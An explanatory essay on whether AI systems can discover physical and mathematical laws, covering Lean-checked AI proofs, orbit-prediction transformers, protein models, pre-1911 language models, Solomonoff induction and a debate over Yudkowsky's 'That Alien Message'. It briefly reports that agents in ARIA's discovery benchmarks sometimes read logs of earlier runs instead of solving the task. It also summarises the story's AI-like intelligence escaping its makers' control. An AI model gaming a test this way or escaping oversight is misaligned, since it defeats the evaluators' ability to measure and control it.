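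The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had been working on the Navier–Stokes problem, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denies this. Lean can't settle the dispute because it checks whether a proof is valid, not how somebody found it.

The most thoroughly checked of the famous results came on 20 November, when Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis concerns the distribution of prime numbers and had been open since 1859. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean code. The Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified it a day later after checking four things:

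- Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, the shared library of Lean mathematics.
- Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same exported proof.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the code proved exactly that statement.
- Several proof checkers, some of them written independently in other programming languages, accepted the proof.

This is strong evidence against the view that a language model can only repeat solutions from its training data, but weaker evidence about what a model can do alone. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) reports that Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he understood. Claude then supplied key steps, including some that he admitted he had not yet mastered. On the same day, another mathematician announced a separate 900-page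 draft proof by Alessandro Maria Masullo, written without AI. Reviewers were still checking that proof when Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* appeared.

The companies haven't disclosed enough about their training to show how much of this success comes from verifiable rewards. Large-scale search probably contributed too. A system can tolerate thousands of failed arguments if a checker reliably rejects them. For Navier–Stokes, OpenAI used about 10,000 cooperating agents, according to e15. If all of them had worked for the full 88 hours, that would equal about 100 years of continuous work by one agent.

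In mathematics, the axioms and rules of inference determine which proofs are valid, just as the rules of the stick game determine who wins from six sticks. Physical questions also depend on facts the checker doesn't have. For example, Alpöge and Buckmaster claim in their Navier–Stokes paper that the equations allow a calm fluid to reach infinite speed. A valid proof would establish this about the equations, but we would need measurements to find out where they stop describing real water.

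## Do learned models discover the laws behind their data?

In the Navier–Stokes work, OpenAI's model started from equations that physicists had long known. Finding such equations from observations is a different task. In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler worked out that each planet moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus, which let astronomers predict its position accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of force that also covers tides, comets and falling objects. A model that has learned only the equivalent of Kepler's ellipses can predict planets about as well as one that has learned Newton's law, so a held-out test on planets may not distinguish them, even though the difference matters when the task changes.

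### Accurate orbits, wrong forces

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, to predict the planets' next positions from their earlier positions alone. The network had 109 million weights. The researchers divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, so the network could predict the next bin as a language model predicts the next word. On new solar systems, its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that the planet would stay where it was. At 100 steps ahead, it was still about 1,000 times smaller.

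They then trained the network further, or fine-tuned it, to predict the force between a planet and its sun. Newton's law gives this force as

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The researchers fed the network's force predictions to a symbolic regression program, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers. They did this for five random samples of test cases, and for comparison they also used a simple predictor that knew the masses, positions and velocities. The table includes three of the five results for the transformer.

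| Source of the predicted forces | Recovered formula for F, up to a constant |
|---|---|
| Predictor with masses, positions and velocities, all five samples | m₁m₂ / r² |
| Transformer, second sample | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| Transformer, fourth sample | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Transformer, fifth sample | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Two of these three formulas omit distance. All five samples came from the same fine-tuned network, so the different formulas don't show that it contains five different laws of gravitation. If its predictions follow no simple formula, the search will return a different poor fit each time. But the search found the right law when the predictions were good, so the transformer's predictions must have been far from that law.

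The force on a planet depends on the planet's mass, which can barely be inferred from its orbit because it cancels out of the acceleration. This could have made the task unfair, so Vafa and colleagues included two labelled forces from each test system in the fine-tuning data. Only the distance varied in the rest of that system. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, where both masses can be inferred from the motion, but the recovered formula, m₁/e^r, was still wrong.

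### The inductive-bias probe

Force is only one quantity, so Vafa and colleagues also devised a more general test, the inductive-bias probe, which examines how a trained network generalises from small amounts of new data. The tester first specifies the state, the facts that determine what happens next. For an orbit, these are the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The tester then creates many small datasets whose answers depend only on the state, fine-tunes a separate copy of the network on each, and compares the copies' answers to new inputs.

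In one experiment, a counter moves along a row of five squares, starting from the first. The sequences "right, right, left" and "right, stay, stay" both end on the second square. For each dataset, the researchers labelled every square 0 or 1 at random and fine-tuned the network on 100 examples. A network that keeps track of the square should give those two sequences the same answer, whatever the labels are. If m_D is the network after fine-tuning on dataset D, the two measures are

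respecting state = Pr[ m_D(x) = m_D(x′) ] when x and x′ have the same state,

distinguishing state = 1 − Pr[ m_D(x) = m_D(x′) ] when their states differ.

On both measures, 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect. Both are necessary, because a network that gives every input the same answer always treats inputs with the same state alike but cannot tell different states apart. After learning to predict legal moves without error, the transformer scored only 0.48 and 0.68. An LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a sequence one step at a time, scored 0.78 and 0.92. For orbits, a version of the probe for continuous quantities showed that the transformer often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

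Tests on the board game Othello suggest what the networks learn instead. A transformer's top prediction was a legal move 99.9% of the time, but its probe scores were 0.70 and 0.62. The networks were more likely to treat two different boards as the same if both allowed the same next moves. They seem to have kept the information needed to predict legal moves and lost some of the rest, which fits what their training rewarded.

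The models had still learned something useful about the board. After fine-tuning to predict which colour had more pieces, the transformer reached 96% accuracy, compared with 75% for a transformer without the earlier training. The probe therefore measures how far a network relies on the exact state, and a network with a low score may still have learned something that helps with new tasks.

Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on three language models: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received a planet's positions relative to its sun at 450 times, along with the force at ten of those times, and had to predict the remaining forces. The prompt didn't mention that the numbers were forces. In the researchers' example, multiplying either of the first two known values by r², the squared distance from the sun, gives about 0.0212, so anyone who suspected an inverse-square law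 could divide 0.0212 by r² to get the missing values. At the last position, where r² is 656.5, the answer is 0.0000323.

Most of the models' predictions were poor, although their training text must have included Newton's law many times. Training on a law evidently doesn't ensure that a model will use it where it applies. However, the test covered only five solar systems and the models date from 2025, so the result may not hold for current models.

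### Three changes to the network

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) identified three design problems behind the orbit transformer's failure. The first was its use of bins to represent position. A transformer starts with a random list of numbers for each bin, so neighbouring bins are initially as unrelated as distant ones, and the network has to learn from data how the bins are arranged in space. When Liu and colleagues used a linear formula to recover each bin's coordinate from the trained network, they got an R² of 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as a fuzzy cloud. A network with such a poor map of space would have trouble calculating distance, let alone force.

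In smaller experiments on a one-dimensional wave, the error in the map followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15,

where V is the number of bins and D is the amount of training data. Doubling the number of bins therefore makes the error 2.5 times as large, and it takes about 2.2 times as much data to compensate. More bins make the positions more precise but the map harder to learn.

The researchers could avoid this by giving the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers, but that led to the second problem. Small errors accumulated when the network used its own predictions as inputs, and the predicted planet often fell into the sun or flew away. Adding random noise to the past positions during training taught the network to tolerate such errors. With the best noise level, this method worked better than binning the coordinates at every amount of data they tried.

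The network still preferred ellipses to forces. The third change was to limit how many past positions it could use. Newton's law needs only the last two, because over a short time Δ,

next position ≈ 2 × (current position) − (previous position) + Δ² × (acceleration).

In Liu and colleagues' simulations, Δ was 0.2, and the acceleration at distance r was 1/r² towards the sun. Suppose a planet on a circular orbit of radius 1 is now at (1, 0) and was at (0.9801, −0.1987) one step earlier. Its acceleration is (−1, 0), so the formula gives (0.9799, 0.1987) as its next position. The true next position is (0.9801, 0.1987).

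Liu and colleagues then checked how accurately they could read different quantities from inside the network.

| Past positions available | Force (R²) | Shape of the ellipse (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | About 0.9 |
| 100 | About 0.9 | 0.998 |

The network represented the ellipse almost perfectly, as Kepler did, when it was given a long history of positions, but represented the force when it was given only two. The network with the long history predicted distant future positions more accurately, because fitting an ellipse to many points is less sensitive to noise. A developer who chose between the two by prediction error would therefore keep the one that represented the ellipse. The cows and camels example has the same problem, because models that relied on the background did better on the held-out test.

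The researchers describe the restriction to recent positions as a minimal assumption, and it doesn't specify anything about gravity. However, they chose two positions because they already knew that Newton's equation needs two. Two were also enough because the sun always had the same mass in their simulation. In Vafa and colleagues' data, the sun's mass varied, and a planet's last two positions give its velocity but not the strength of the sun's pull. A network would need at least a third position to infer that strength.

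The force can be read from the network with two positions, but this doesn't show that the network would use it in a new task, and Liu and colleagues did not repeat the fine-tuning test that the original transformer had failed. They speculate that a network with the right mechanism would generalise to situations far from its training data. Adding a second large planet could test this, because the orbits would no longer be exact ellipses but Newton's law would still hold. Richens and Everitt's theorem suggests why ordinary orbit data might not be enough, since the theorem derives causal knowledge from success under many interventions and these networks were never exposed to any.

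### Searching for equations directly

Other programs look for a formula from the start. AI Feynman, by Silviu-Marian Udrescu and Max Tegmark of MIT, tries a series of strategies on a table of numbers. Deccan Herald's *Can a computer devise a theory of everything* reports that the researchers used 100 equations from Richard Feynman's physics lectures to generate data, and that the program recovered all 100.

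That is impressive, but the data was generated from the equations, so each table already contained the right quantities. For gravitation, the program received the force, the gravitational constant, both masses and the coordinates of both bodies. It had to calculate the distance from the coordinates, but it didn't have to come up with the ideas of mass and force. Vafa and colleagues' comparison predictor had a similar advantage, and it only averaged the two most similar cases. Once someone has chosen the right variables, finding the formula can be fairly easy. Astronomers in Kepler's time had no measurements of forces or planetary masses and had to work from angles in the sky. Newton had to work out which quantities mattered.

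People can also build prior knowledge into the search method. In 2009, Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson presented a program that found conservation laws in measurements of pendulums and other moving systems, and claimed it needed no prior knowledge of physics. Christopher Hillar and Friedrich Sommer showed in 2012 that the program's way of scoring candidate formulas implicitly contained Newton's second law and Hamilton's equations of motion. Lemos and colleagues recovered the law of gravitation from orbital data in 2023, but Vafa and colleagues point out that Lemos's team had built Newton's laws of motion into the network.

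The programs are still useful for the kind of problem that Lemos and colleagues solved, in which a scientist knows the laws of motion but not the force between two objects. These successes leave open whether a program could find the right variables and the general form of the laws by itself.

### Changing a protein's charges

In biochemistry, the physical laws are well known, but they act on thousands of atoms at once. Models that predict how a protein binds another molecule learn mostly from known structures. Researchers can test whether these models have learned the physics by making a change that should prevent binding.

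ATP, a molecule that carries energy in cells, is negatively charged, so positive charges on a protein help hold it in place. Reversing those charges should push it away. *The physical foundation beneath protein generative modeling* (2026) describes a test of this kind on models that predict the shapes of a protein and its binding partner together. It reports that the models still put ATP in the same place after the charges were reversed, with little loss of confidence. The paper interprets this as a sign that the models interpolate between training examples and don't adequately represent the physics.

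The unchanged position is weaker evidence than the unchanged confidence. A model that has to put the molecule somewhere may reasonably choose the usual pocket, but it should become much less sure. One likely explanation is that the altered protein still resembles many others that do bind ATP, and the model has seen few examples of failed binding. That resemblance would then act as a shortcut, as grass did for recognizing cows. According to the same paper, these models also tend to do worse on longer proteins, though the same physics applies at any length.

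A related test changed single building blocks of proteins and compared predicted shapes with measured ones. Most such changes deform a protein only slightly, but some deform it a lot. For the large deformations, *Towards Accurate Prediction of Mutation-Induced Changes in Protein Structure* (2026) found that AlphaFold 3, a leading structure predictor, gave shapes close to that of the unaltered protein. It did worse than a baseline that used only the normal variation between repeated measurements of the same protein. AlphaFold 3 may still be very accurate for natural proteins, but its predictions are least reliable for researchers who want to know what a damaging mutation does.

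### A model that stops at 1911

Language models can learn physical laws by reading about them, which makes it hard to tell whether they could have discovered any. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested testing this by training a model only on text up to 1911 and seeing whether it can arrive at general relativity, Einstein's 1915 theory of gravity.

Such a model would have a lot to work with. Einstein had published special relativity in 1905, and mathematicians had already developed the geometry of curved spaces. Astronomers also knew that Mercury's orbit turned by about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's law could explain. In June 1911, Einstein predicted that the sun's gravity would bend starlight by 0.83 arcseconds, about half the value that general relativity gives. A model that only suggested that gravity bends light would therefore have repeated a published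 idea. To pass, a model should produce equations that give the right values for both Mercury's orbit and the bending of starlight. Much of the important work was in German, so a model trained only on English text would be at a serious disadvantage.

*The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposes extending the idea to other scientific breakthroughs. One success could come from a lucky guess or a hidden clue, so a series of discoveries would be more convincing.

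In April 2026, talkie-1930 was the largest model of this kind that its developers knew of (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026). It has 13 billion weights and was trained on 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of English text from before 1931. It is unsuitable for Hassabis's test because that text includes 15 years of writing about general relativity. *Introducing talkie* suggests testing whether such models can arrive at later ideas, such as the helicopter design that Igor Sikorsky patented in 1935 or those in Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computation.

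Levine and colleagues have so far tested whether models trained on old text can learn to program in Python. Each model saw a few example programs and had 100 attempts at each problem. These models did far worse than models of the same design trained on the modern web, though they improved slowly with size. All their correct answers were either one-line programs or small changes to an example. In the best case, one of the old-text models, talkie, received a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places along the alphabet, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. It may, but with 100 attempts, a model that often copies the example and changes one symbol could also succeed by luck.

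Text from after the cutoff can also enter the training data, through a wrong date or a modern introduction to an old book. The developers built a filter to remove such text, but Levine and colleagues found that talkie could still give information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. The developers also used modern Claude models to train its conversational version, which they admit influenced its behaviour. An earlier version answered in lists, like a website.

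Researchers can look for leaks by asking a model about events after its training cutoff. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) does this with a set of 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. A correct answer suggests a leak, but wrong answers can't rule one out. A model might fail every question about later wars and elections even if its training data included a modern footnote on Einstein.

Michael Hla's GPT-1900 has an earlier cutoff but only 3.29 billion weights. Its standard version includes some text from after 1900, according to the model card *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, so Hla trained a separate version without it. He then trained that version further on pre-1900 physics texts, as a step towards reinforcement learning on discovery. A related model, *GPT-1905*, learned from about 40 billion tokens, including early work by Max Planck but not special relativity.

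These models are probably too small for their failures to tell us much. *A Language Model from 1913* reports that GPT-1900 got 23.9% right on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions that mostly have four possible answers, which is about what random guessing would achieve. Some of the questions may assume later knowledge, but a model that can't answer school science questions is unlikely to discover relativity. Even talkie knows little by current standards. In *Chronologic* (2026), a study of how well language models represent the past, talkie's conversational version scored 22.6 on knowledge questions, compared with 94.4 for Kimi K3, a large modern model.

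Levine and colleagues planned to release a model comparable to GPT-3 in the summer of 2026, but *Chronologic*, which appeared that September, still used the 13-billion-weight version. They estimated that they could collect more than a trillion tokens of old text, though a 1911 cutoff would leave less. The quality of the text also limits progress. For the same computation, training on ordinary machine transcriptions of old books gave 30% of the performance of training on human transcriptions, and simple cleaning raised this to about 70%.

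Researchers can test today's largest models without old text by inventing laws that nobody has written about. ARIA (2026), a British government research agency, has built benchmarks in which an AI agent must discover the rules of a hidden simulator. Leaks are a problem here too, because in early runs, agents that could see old logs sometimes tried to read about previous attempts instead of working out the rules. Developers of these tests therefore have to control what an agent can find on the computer as carefully as talkie's developers have to check the dates of their books.

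## How much could an ideal reasoner infer from little data?

The orbit transformer was trained on 10 million simulated solar systems and did not learn Newton's law, which Newton worked out from only one. A better reasoner can evidently do more with less data. To see how much more, we can ask what the best possible reasoner would conclude from a given set of observations, however much computation it needed.

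### Evidence in bits

Bayes' rule describes how evidence should change a belief. For two hypotheses A and B,

odds after = odds before × P(data | A) / P(data | B).

Taking base-2 logarithms turns the multiplication into addition and gives the evidence in bits. One bit in favour of A doubles its odds, and ten bits multiply them by 1,024. If the data are equally probable under both hypotheses, they provide zero bits of evidence.

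Suppose a coin is either fair or lands heads 70% of the time. Each head gives log₂(0.7/0.5) = 0.49 bits in favour of the bias, and each tail gives 0.74 bits against it. If the coin is biased, each toss gives an average of 0.12 bits in favour of the bias, so someone who starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 against it needs about 84 tosses to reach even odds.

A coin toss takes one bit to record, but on average it provides only 0.12 bits of evidence about the coin's bias. Similarly, a photograph can take up several megabytes and contain almost no evidence about gravity.

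### Solomonoff induction

Bayes' rule needs a prior to start from. In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed one that covers every hypothesis a computer program can express. As *Solomonoff-Inspired Hypothesis Ranking with LLMs for Prediction Under Uncertainty* (2025) sets it out, the probability of a string of data x is

M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|),

where the sum runs over all programs p whose output begins with x, and |p| is the length of p in bits. The probability that the next symbol is a is then M(xa)/M(x). Each extra bit of length halves a program's weight, so short programs dominate the prediction.

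Suppose the data are 01010101 and only two programs fit. One is 10 bits long and repeats "01" forever. The other is 16 bits long and prints these eight digits, then only ones. The shorter program has 64 times the weight, so the probability that the next digit is 0 is 64/65, or 98.5%.

If a program of length L generates the data, a reasoner that always guesses the more probable next bit will make at most L mistakes. M(x), the total weight of the programs that fit the data so far, starts at 1 or less. It never falls below 2^(−L), because the true program always fits. Each wrong guess at least halves M(x), because at least half the weight was on programs that the new bit rules out. A 500-bit program could therefore cause at most 500 wrong guesses, even in an infinite sequence. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a thesis on ideal learning agents, gives a looser limit of about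 1.4L.

Similar results hold for random sources. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* cites Solomonoff's theorem that the complexity of the true distribution limits the total squared gap between his method's predictions and the true probabilities. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) points out that the reasoner can predict well without identifying the true distribution.

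These guarantees don't require the training and target distributions to match, because the data form a single sequence that includes any change in conditions. But they limit only the total number of mistakes, not when they happen. If a sequence contains a million zeros and then only ones, the reasoner will almost certainly predict a zero at the switch. An ideal reasoner that had seen only dry roads could make the same kind of mistake on the first wet one.

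### What the guarantee depends on

The length of a program depends on the reference machine that runs it, which is roughly the choice of programming language. If a 100-bit translator can convert programs for one machine into programs for another, switching to the second adds at most 100 bits to any program. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* notes that the limit on total error changes only by a constant, and that even terrible choices of machine work in the long run.

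With little data, that constant can determine the answer. A difference of 100 bits can change the odds between two theories by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. On a machine with Newton's law as a built-in instruction, the law takes few bits to state, so it ranks high before any data is seen. Someone has to choose the machine, and that choice is an inductive bias.

Solomonoff's prior is also impossible to compute. Its sum includes infinitely many programs, and no general method can determine which of them will produce the required output. No computable predictor can fully replace it, because every such predictor fails on some computable sequence. *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives a simple version of the philosopher Hilary Putnam's argument for this. For any predictor that a computer can run, a second program can calculate the probability that the predictor gives to each possible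 next bit, then output a bit whose probability is at most 50%. The resulting sequence is computable, but the predictor never learns to predict it.

Defenders of the method can reply that the choice of machine doesn't matter in the long run, and that a computable approximation would be good enough in practice. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) argues that these replies are incompatible, because no computable approximation has the same long-run behaviour. More limited versions may still be feasible. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) shows that efficient prediction is possible if one can feasibly estimate the length of the shortest program that produces a string within a time limit.

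Even the ideal method assumes that a computable process generates the data. Sterkenburg considers this assumption very general but hard to evaluate, because nature need not be computable.

### That Alien Message

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, used Solomonoff induction as a standard of comparison in his 2008 story *That Alien Message*. The story is set in a world of people much more intelligent than we are. Stars begin to flicker, one per second, and transmit 4,194,304 bits over about seven weeks. Scientists work out that the bits form a grid and that the grid may be a projection of objects in a five-dimensional space. They test their theories by showing students only the first 32 rows and asking them to predict the other 224.

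A second grid arrives ten years later and is consistent with small movements of those objects. A third, ten years after that, forces a major revision of the proposed laws of motion, but later grids look much as expected. The senders turn out to be slow, rather dim aliens running a simulation that contains the Earth, and humanity eventually escapes their control. The humans stand for an AI that thinks much faster than its makers.

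Yudkowsky concludes from this story that even Einstein used his observations very inefficiently. He claims that a Bayesian superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity by the third frame. It might still favor Newtonian mechanics, but general relativity would be "a hypothesis under direct consideration". He adds that it might even guess the theory from the first frame, if that frame showed a bent blade of grass.

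The argument has four premises:

1. The laws of physics are simple in an absolute sense.
2. A reasoner can develop the necessary mathematics in advance, as Bernhard Riemann invented his geometries before Einstein had a use for them.
3. Observations contain far more information than people extract from them.
4. A superintelligence could do an enormous amount of thinking about each observation, like a civilisation that spends ten years on every frame.

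Yudkowsky also grants that there are limits. One more bit of data cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. A repetitive message contains no more information than its compressed version. A reasoner learns nothing about a quantity from a bit that is uncorrelated with it across all the worlds the reasoner considers probable. Yudkowsky would bet, though not at extreme odds, that no superintelligence will come close to using its observations with full efficiency.

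The first of these limits implies that picking out one of a billion equally likely hypotheses takes at least 30 bits. A reasoner that eliminated only a quarter of the remaining hypotheses with each bit would need 73. Perfect inference would therefore need less than half as much data in this case, but it would still need at least 30 bits.

One reader objected that the people in the story had learned about objects, motion and cause from their own rich world before the first star flickered, while an AI with only three frames would not have. Yudkowsky's second premise partly answers this, since mathematicians could study projections from three dimensions to two without having seen one. It's harder to explain why a reasoner with no experience would try that hypothesis early. The story is therefore better evidence about how much a reasoner with extensive background knowledge could learn from a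 little new data than about how much one with no experience could.

### Three frames of a falling apple

A computational physicist who writes as titotal replied in 2023 with *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?*. Titotal interprets Yudkowsky's claim more strongly than he worded it. In this version, three frames would make Newtonian gravity highly probable, and one frame each of an apple and a blade of grass would make general relativity fairly probable. Refuting this version doesn't refute the claim that a superintelligence would merely consider general relativity as a hypothesis.

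Three frames provide some useful information. As titotal grants, a reasoner could infer that a turning apple is a solid three-dimensional object, because points near the middle of its image move further than points near the edge. At 30 frames per second, an apple released from rest falls 5.4 mm by the second frame and 21.8 mm by the third. It falls 10.9 mm further in the second interval than in the first, which gives an acceleration of 9.8 m/s². But three positions always fit some parabola, so the reasoner needs a fourth frame to test whether the acceleration is constant. The reasoner also can't convert the video's pixel distances to metres without knowing the apple's size or distance.

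Further frames soon add very little. The twenty-first frame of a steady fall is almost entirely predictable from the first twenty.

Newton's law also implies that two apples attract each other, but a webcam could not detect this. The reply gets some of the numbers wrong, apparently by failing to divide the force by the apple's mass. For two 0.1 kg apples half a metre apart, the acceleration of each is

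G m / r² = 6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ × 0.1 / 0.5² = 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ m/s².

In ten seconds, each apple would move about 1.3 nanometres, roughly ten times as far as titotal calculated. With no other forces, they would collide after about 30 hours rather than five days. The conclusion still holds, because a nanometre is about a million times smaller than the millimetre or so that one pixel might cover. By titotal's estimate, a gentle breeze pushes on an apple with 0.02 newtons of force, which is billions of times stronger than the attraction between the apples.

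The reply also gives the anomaly in Mercury's orbit as 38 arcseconds per century instead of 43, but a video of an apple wouldn't show an anomaly of either size.

Another objection is that titotal's example pictures were computer graphics. No law of gravity produced them, so a reasoner that deduced general relativity from them would have been wrong about how they were made. Some commenters replied that a real apple depends on chemistry and nuclear physics, so the existence of apples is evidence for laws that can produce them. That argument is reasonable if the reasoner knows the picture is a photograph, but it can't establish that from the pixels alone.

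### What the frames leave open

A quantity is identifiable if the available kind of data could settle it, given enough of it. Falling objects near the ground identify g, the acceleration due to gravity. In Newton's theory,

g = G M / R²,

where M is the Earth's mass and R its radius. A planet with twice the radius and four times the mass has the same g, so an apple would fall in the same way there. If the measurements reveal only g, a million videos can't distinguish the two planets.

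Gravity weakens with height by about 3 parts in 10 million per metre, so a reasoner with a sufficiently accurate instrument could calculate R from the difference. That would give the product GM, but not the mass M itself. Henry Cavendish supplied the missing information in the 18th century by measuring the attraction between known masses in a laboratory. According to titotal, this took a 160 kg ball, a very sensitive balance and an enclosure to keep out the wind.

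The cause of the fall is also undetermined. The camera might be in an accelerating spaceship, or the ground might pull on every object with a force that doesn't depend on the ground's mass. In the reply, titotal argues that Ockham's razor, the preference for simple explanations, counts against Newton's explanation here because it requires an unseen body about 10²⁵ times as massive as anything in the picture. This argument is weaker under Solomonoff's definition of simplicity, which penalises explanations for the length of their description, because a program can write "10²⁵" in very few symbols.

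The better objection is that the extra physics doesn't improve the predictions. A program that moves the apple down with constant acceleration predicts the frames as well as one that also contains a planet and a universal law of attraction. The first program ranks higher because it is shorter.

Commenters disagreed about how much longer the correct theory would be. One cited Yudkowsky's estimate that the laws of physics take about 500 bits, and another guessed less than a kilobyte. But the program must also specify how the laws produce this particular picture, including the planet, the apple, the camera and the encoding of the image. These "bridge rules" may take far more bits than the laws. One commenter therefore expected an ideal reasoner to favour theories whose laws are more complex than Newton's but whose bridge rules are simpler.

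### Watching and intervening

A reader of *That Alien Message* objected that learning what dropping a rock does requires dropping one and comparing it with a rock that nobody dropped. Observation alone is sometimes, but not always, enough to learn what an action does.

Suppose a webcam films an apple tree. The branches shake on half of all days, and an apple falls on 40% of the days with shaking and 10% of the days without. Shaking may loosen the apples, or the wind, which the camera can't record directly, may both shake the branches and blow the apples off, while shaking by itself does nothing. If the branches shake exactly when the wind blows, any given video is equally likely under both hypotheses, so another day of video gives even an ideal reasoner no evidence about which is right.

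Yet the hypotheses predict different results if somebody shakes the tree on a calm day. An apple should fall with probability 40% if shaking is the cause, and 10% if it isn't. A fallen apple gives log₂(0.4/0.1) = 2 bits in favour of shaking, and a day without one gives 0.58 bits against it. If shaking is the cause, 20 such trials yield about 9 bits on average, enough to turn even odds into about 500 to 1.

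A prior can still favour one explanation, perhaps because its program is shorter. The reasoner would then predict what happens when somebody shakes the tree, but the video would provide no evidence for that prediction.

Natural events can sometimes serve as experiments. For example, a squirrel might shake a branch on a calm day, and a video of that would be informative. Patterns among three or more quantities can also sometimes show which causes which, so the scientists in Yudkowsky's story search the message for such patterns. Astronomers can't move planets, but the planets orbit at different distances from the sun, so astronomers can compare its pull at each distance. One commenter mentioned how much astronomers learn about distant stars from their light, and titotal pointed out in reply that they rely on laws already established through experiments on Earth.

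### Thinking of a theory, believing it and using it

Yudkowsky's claim is true of a literal Solomonoff reasoner before the first frame arrives, because such a reasoner already gives some weight to every computable theory, including programs that calculate the consequences of general relativity. The claim is informative only about a reasoner with limited resources, which must choose which theories to examine. If it could examine a million theories, it seems possible that general relativity would be among them and be assigned a tiny probability, but nobody knows how such a reasoner would search.

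To rank general relativity first, a reasoner needs evidence that the theory predicts better than its rivals do. Commenters argued that general relativity may be about as simple as Newton's theory, because its equations are compact even though solving them is hard. Solomonoff's prior depends on the length of a program, not its running time. titotal accepted that general relativity could be the simplest theory for someone who knew everything Einstein knew, but not for someone with three frames. The commenter who had argued for the theory's simplicity said he wasn't defending the claim about three frames.

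Suppose general relativity takes 50 bits more to state than Newton's theory. Near the ground, the two differ by roughly one part in a billion, or about a nanometre over a one-metre fall. An observer who had to estimate g from the same video would simply include that difference in the estimate, so the video would supply almost none of the 50 bits. Mercury's orbit could supply them all. If astronomers measured the 43-arcsecond anomaly with a standard error of 5 arcseconds, and had ruled out other explanations such as an unseen planet, the evidence would be

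(43/5)² / (2 ln 2) ≈ 53 bits.

Using the theory also requires the right parameters. Clocks on navigation satellites run faster than clocks on the ground, and engineers must correct for the difference. The correction depends on the planet's mass and radius. The table gives the correction for a satellite in a circular orbit 20,200 km above the ground, ignoring the planet's rotation.

| Planet's mass (Earth = 1) | Planet's radius (Earth = 1) | Acceleration of a falling apple | Time the satellite clock gains per day |
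|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 1/2 | 9.8 m/s² | 24 microseconds |
| 1 | 1 | 9.8 m/s² | 38 microseconds |
| 4 | 2 | 9.8 m/s² | 50 microseconds |

Light travels 3.6 km in 12 microseconds, so an engineer who used the bottom row on Earth would soon make large errors in position. Someone who knew Einstein's equations perfectly but had only the video of the apple could not tell which row to use. They could find out by measuring the planet's radius, for example by comparing the angles of shadows in two distant towns.

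## When the laws are known, can calculation replace data?

Once an engineer has measured the planet's radius, the satellite clock correction takes only a few lines of arithmetic. Few predictions from known laws take so little work. A calculation needs the laws, the system's state and parameters, and enough computing power to work out the consequences. Physicists have known the main law of chemistry for a century, and the usual obstacle is computing power. In weather forecasting, computers can run the equations fast enough to be useful, but nobody can measure the atmosphere exactly.

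Researchers in both fields now use learned models as well, so we can compare learning and calculation on the same problems.

### The cost of an exact answer

Electrons largely determine how atoms bond, what colour a crystal has and whether a drug sticks to its target. The Schrödinger equation, published in 1926, describes how electrons behave. Its solution is a wavefunction, which assigns a number to every possible arrangement of all the electrons.

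There are far too many arrangements to list. Suppose we divide space into a coarse grid with ten points in each direction, or 1,000 points altogether. The wavefunction of one electron then takes 1,000 numbers. For two electrons it takes a million, because each position of the first can go with any position of the second. In general, N electrons on a grid with K points per dimension take

K^(3N) numbers.

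One sodium atom and one chlorine atom, the basic unit of table salt, have 28 electrons between them, so describing their wavefunction takes 10⁸⁴ numbers. The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Rutile, a common form of titanium dioxide, has 76 electrons in its repeating unit and would take 10²²⁸ numbers.

Electrons are interchangeable, so many of these numbers are duplicates apart from their sign. Removing the duplicates still leaves about 10⁶² for salt. Chemists have methods that keep only the most important parts of the wavefunction, and these can be very accurate for small molecules. But the computation needed for an exact solution grows exponentially with the number of electrons (Luise, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning*). On this grid, a computer with a thousand times the memory could store the wavefunction of a system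 with only one more electron.

### Trading accuracy for time

Density functional theory (DFT), which dates from the 1960s, replaces the wavefunction with the electron density, the average amount of electron at each point. On the same grid, the electron density of salt takes 1,000 numbers instead of 10⁸⁴. The theory is exact in principle because the density determines the lowest possible energy. One part of that energy comes from the exchange-correlation functional, a rule that accounts for quantum interactions between electrons. The exact rule is the same for every molecule and material, but nobody knows it, so chemists choose from hundreds of approximations.

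The simplest method, the local density approximation (LDA), treats the electrons around each point as if they belonged to a uniform gas of the same density. A more accurate method, called GW, calculates how the surrounding electrons weaken the force between any two of them. For N electrons, the computing time grows roughly as N³ for LDA and as N⁴ for a standard GW calculation. Suppose an LDA calculation with 100 electrons takes one minute on a supercomputer and the GW version takes 100 times as long.

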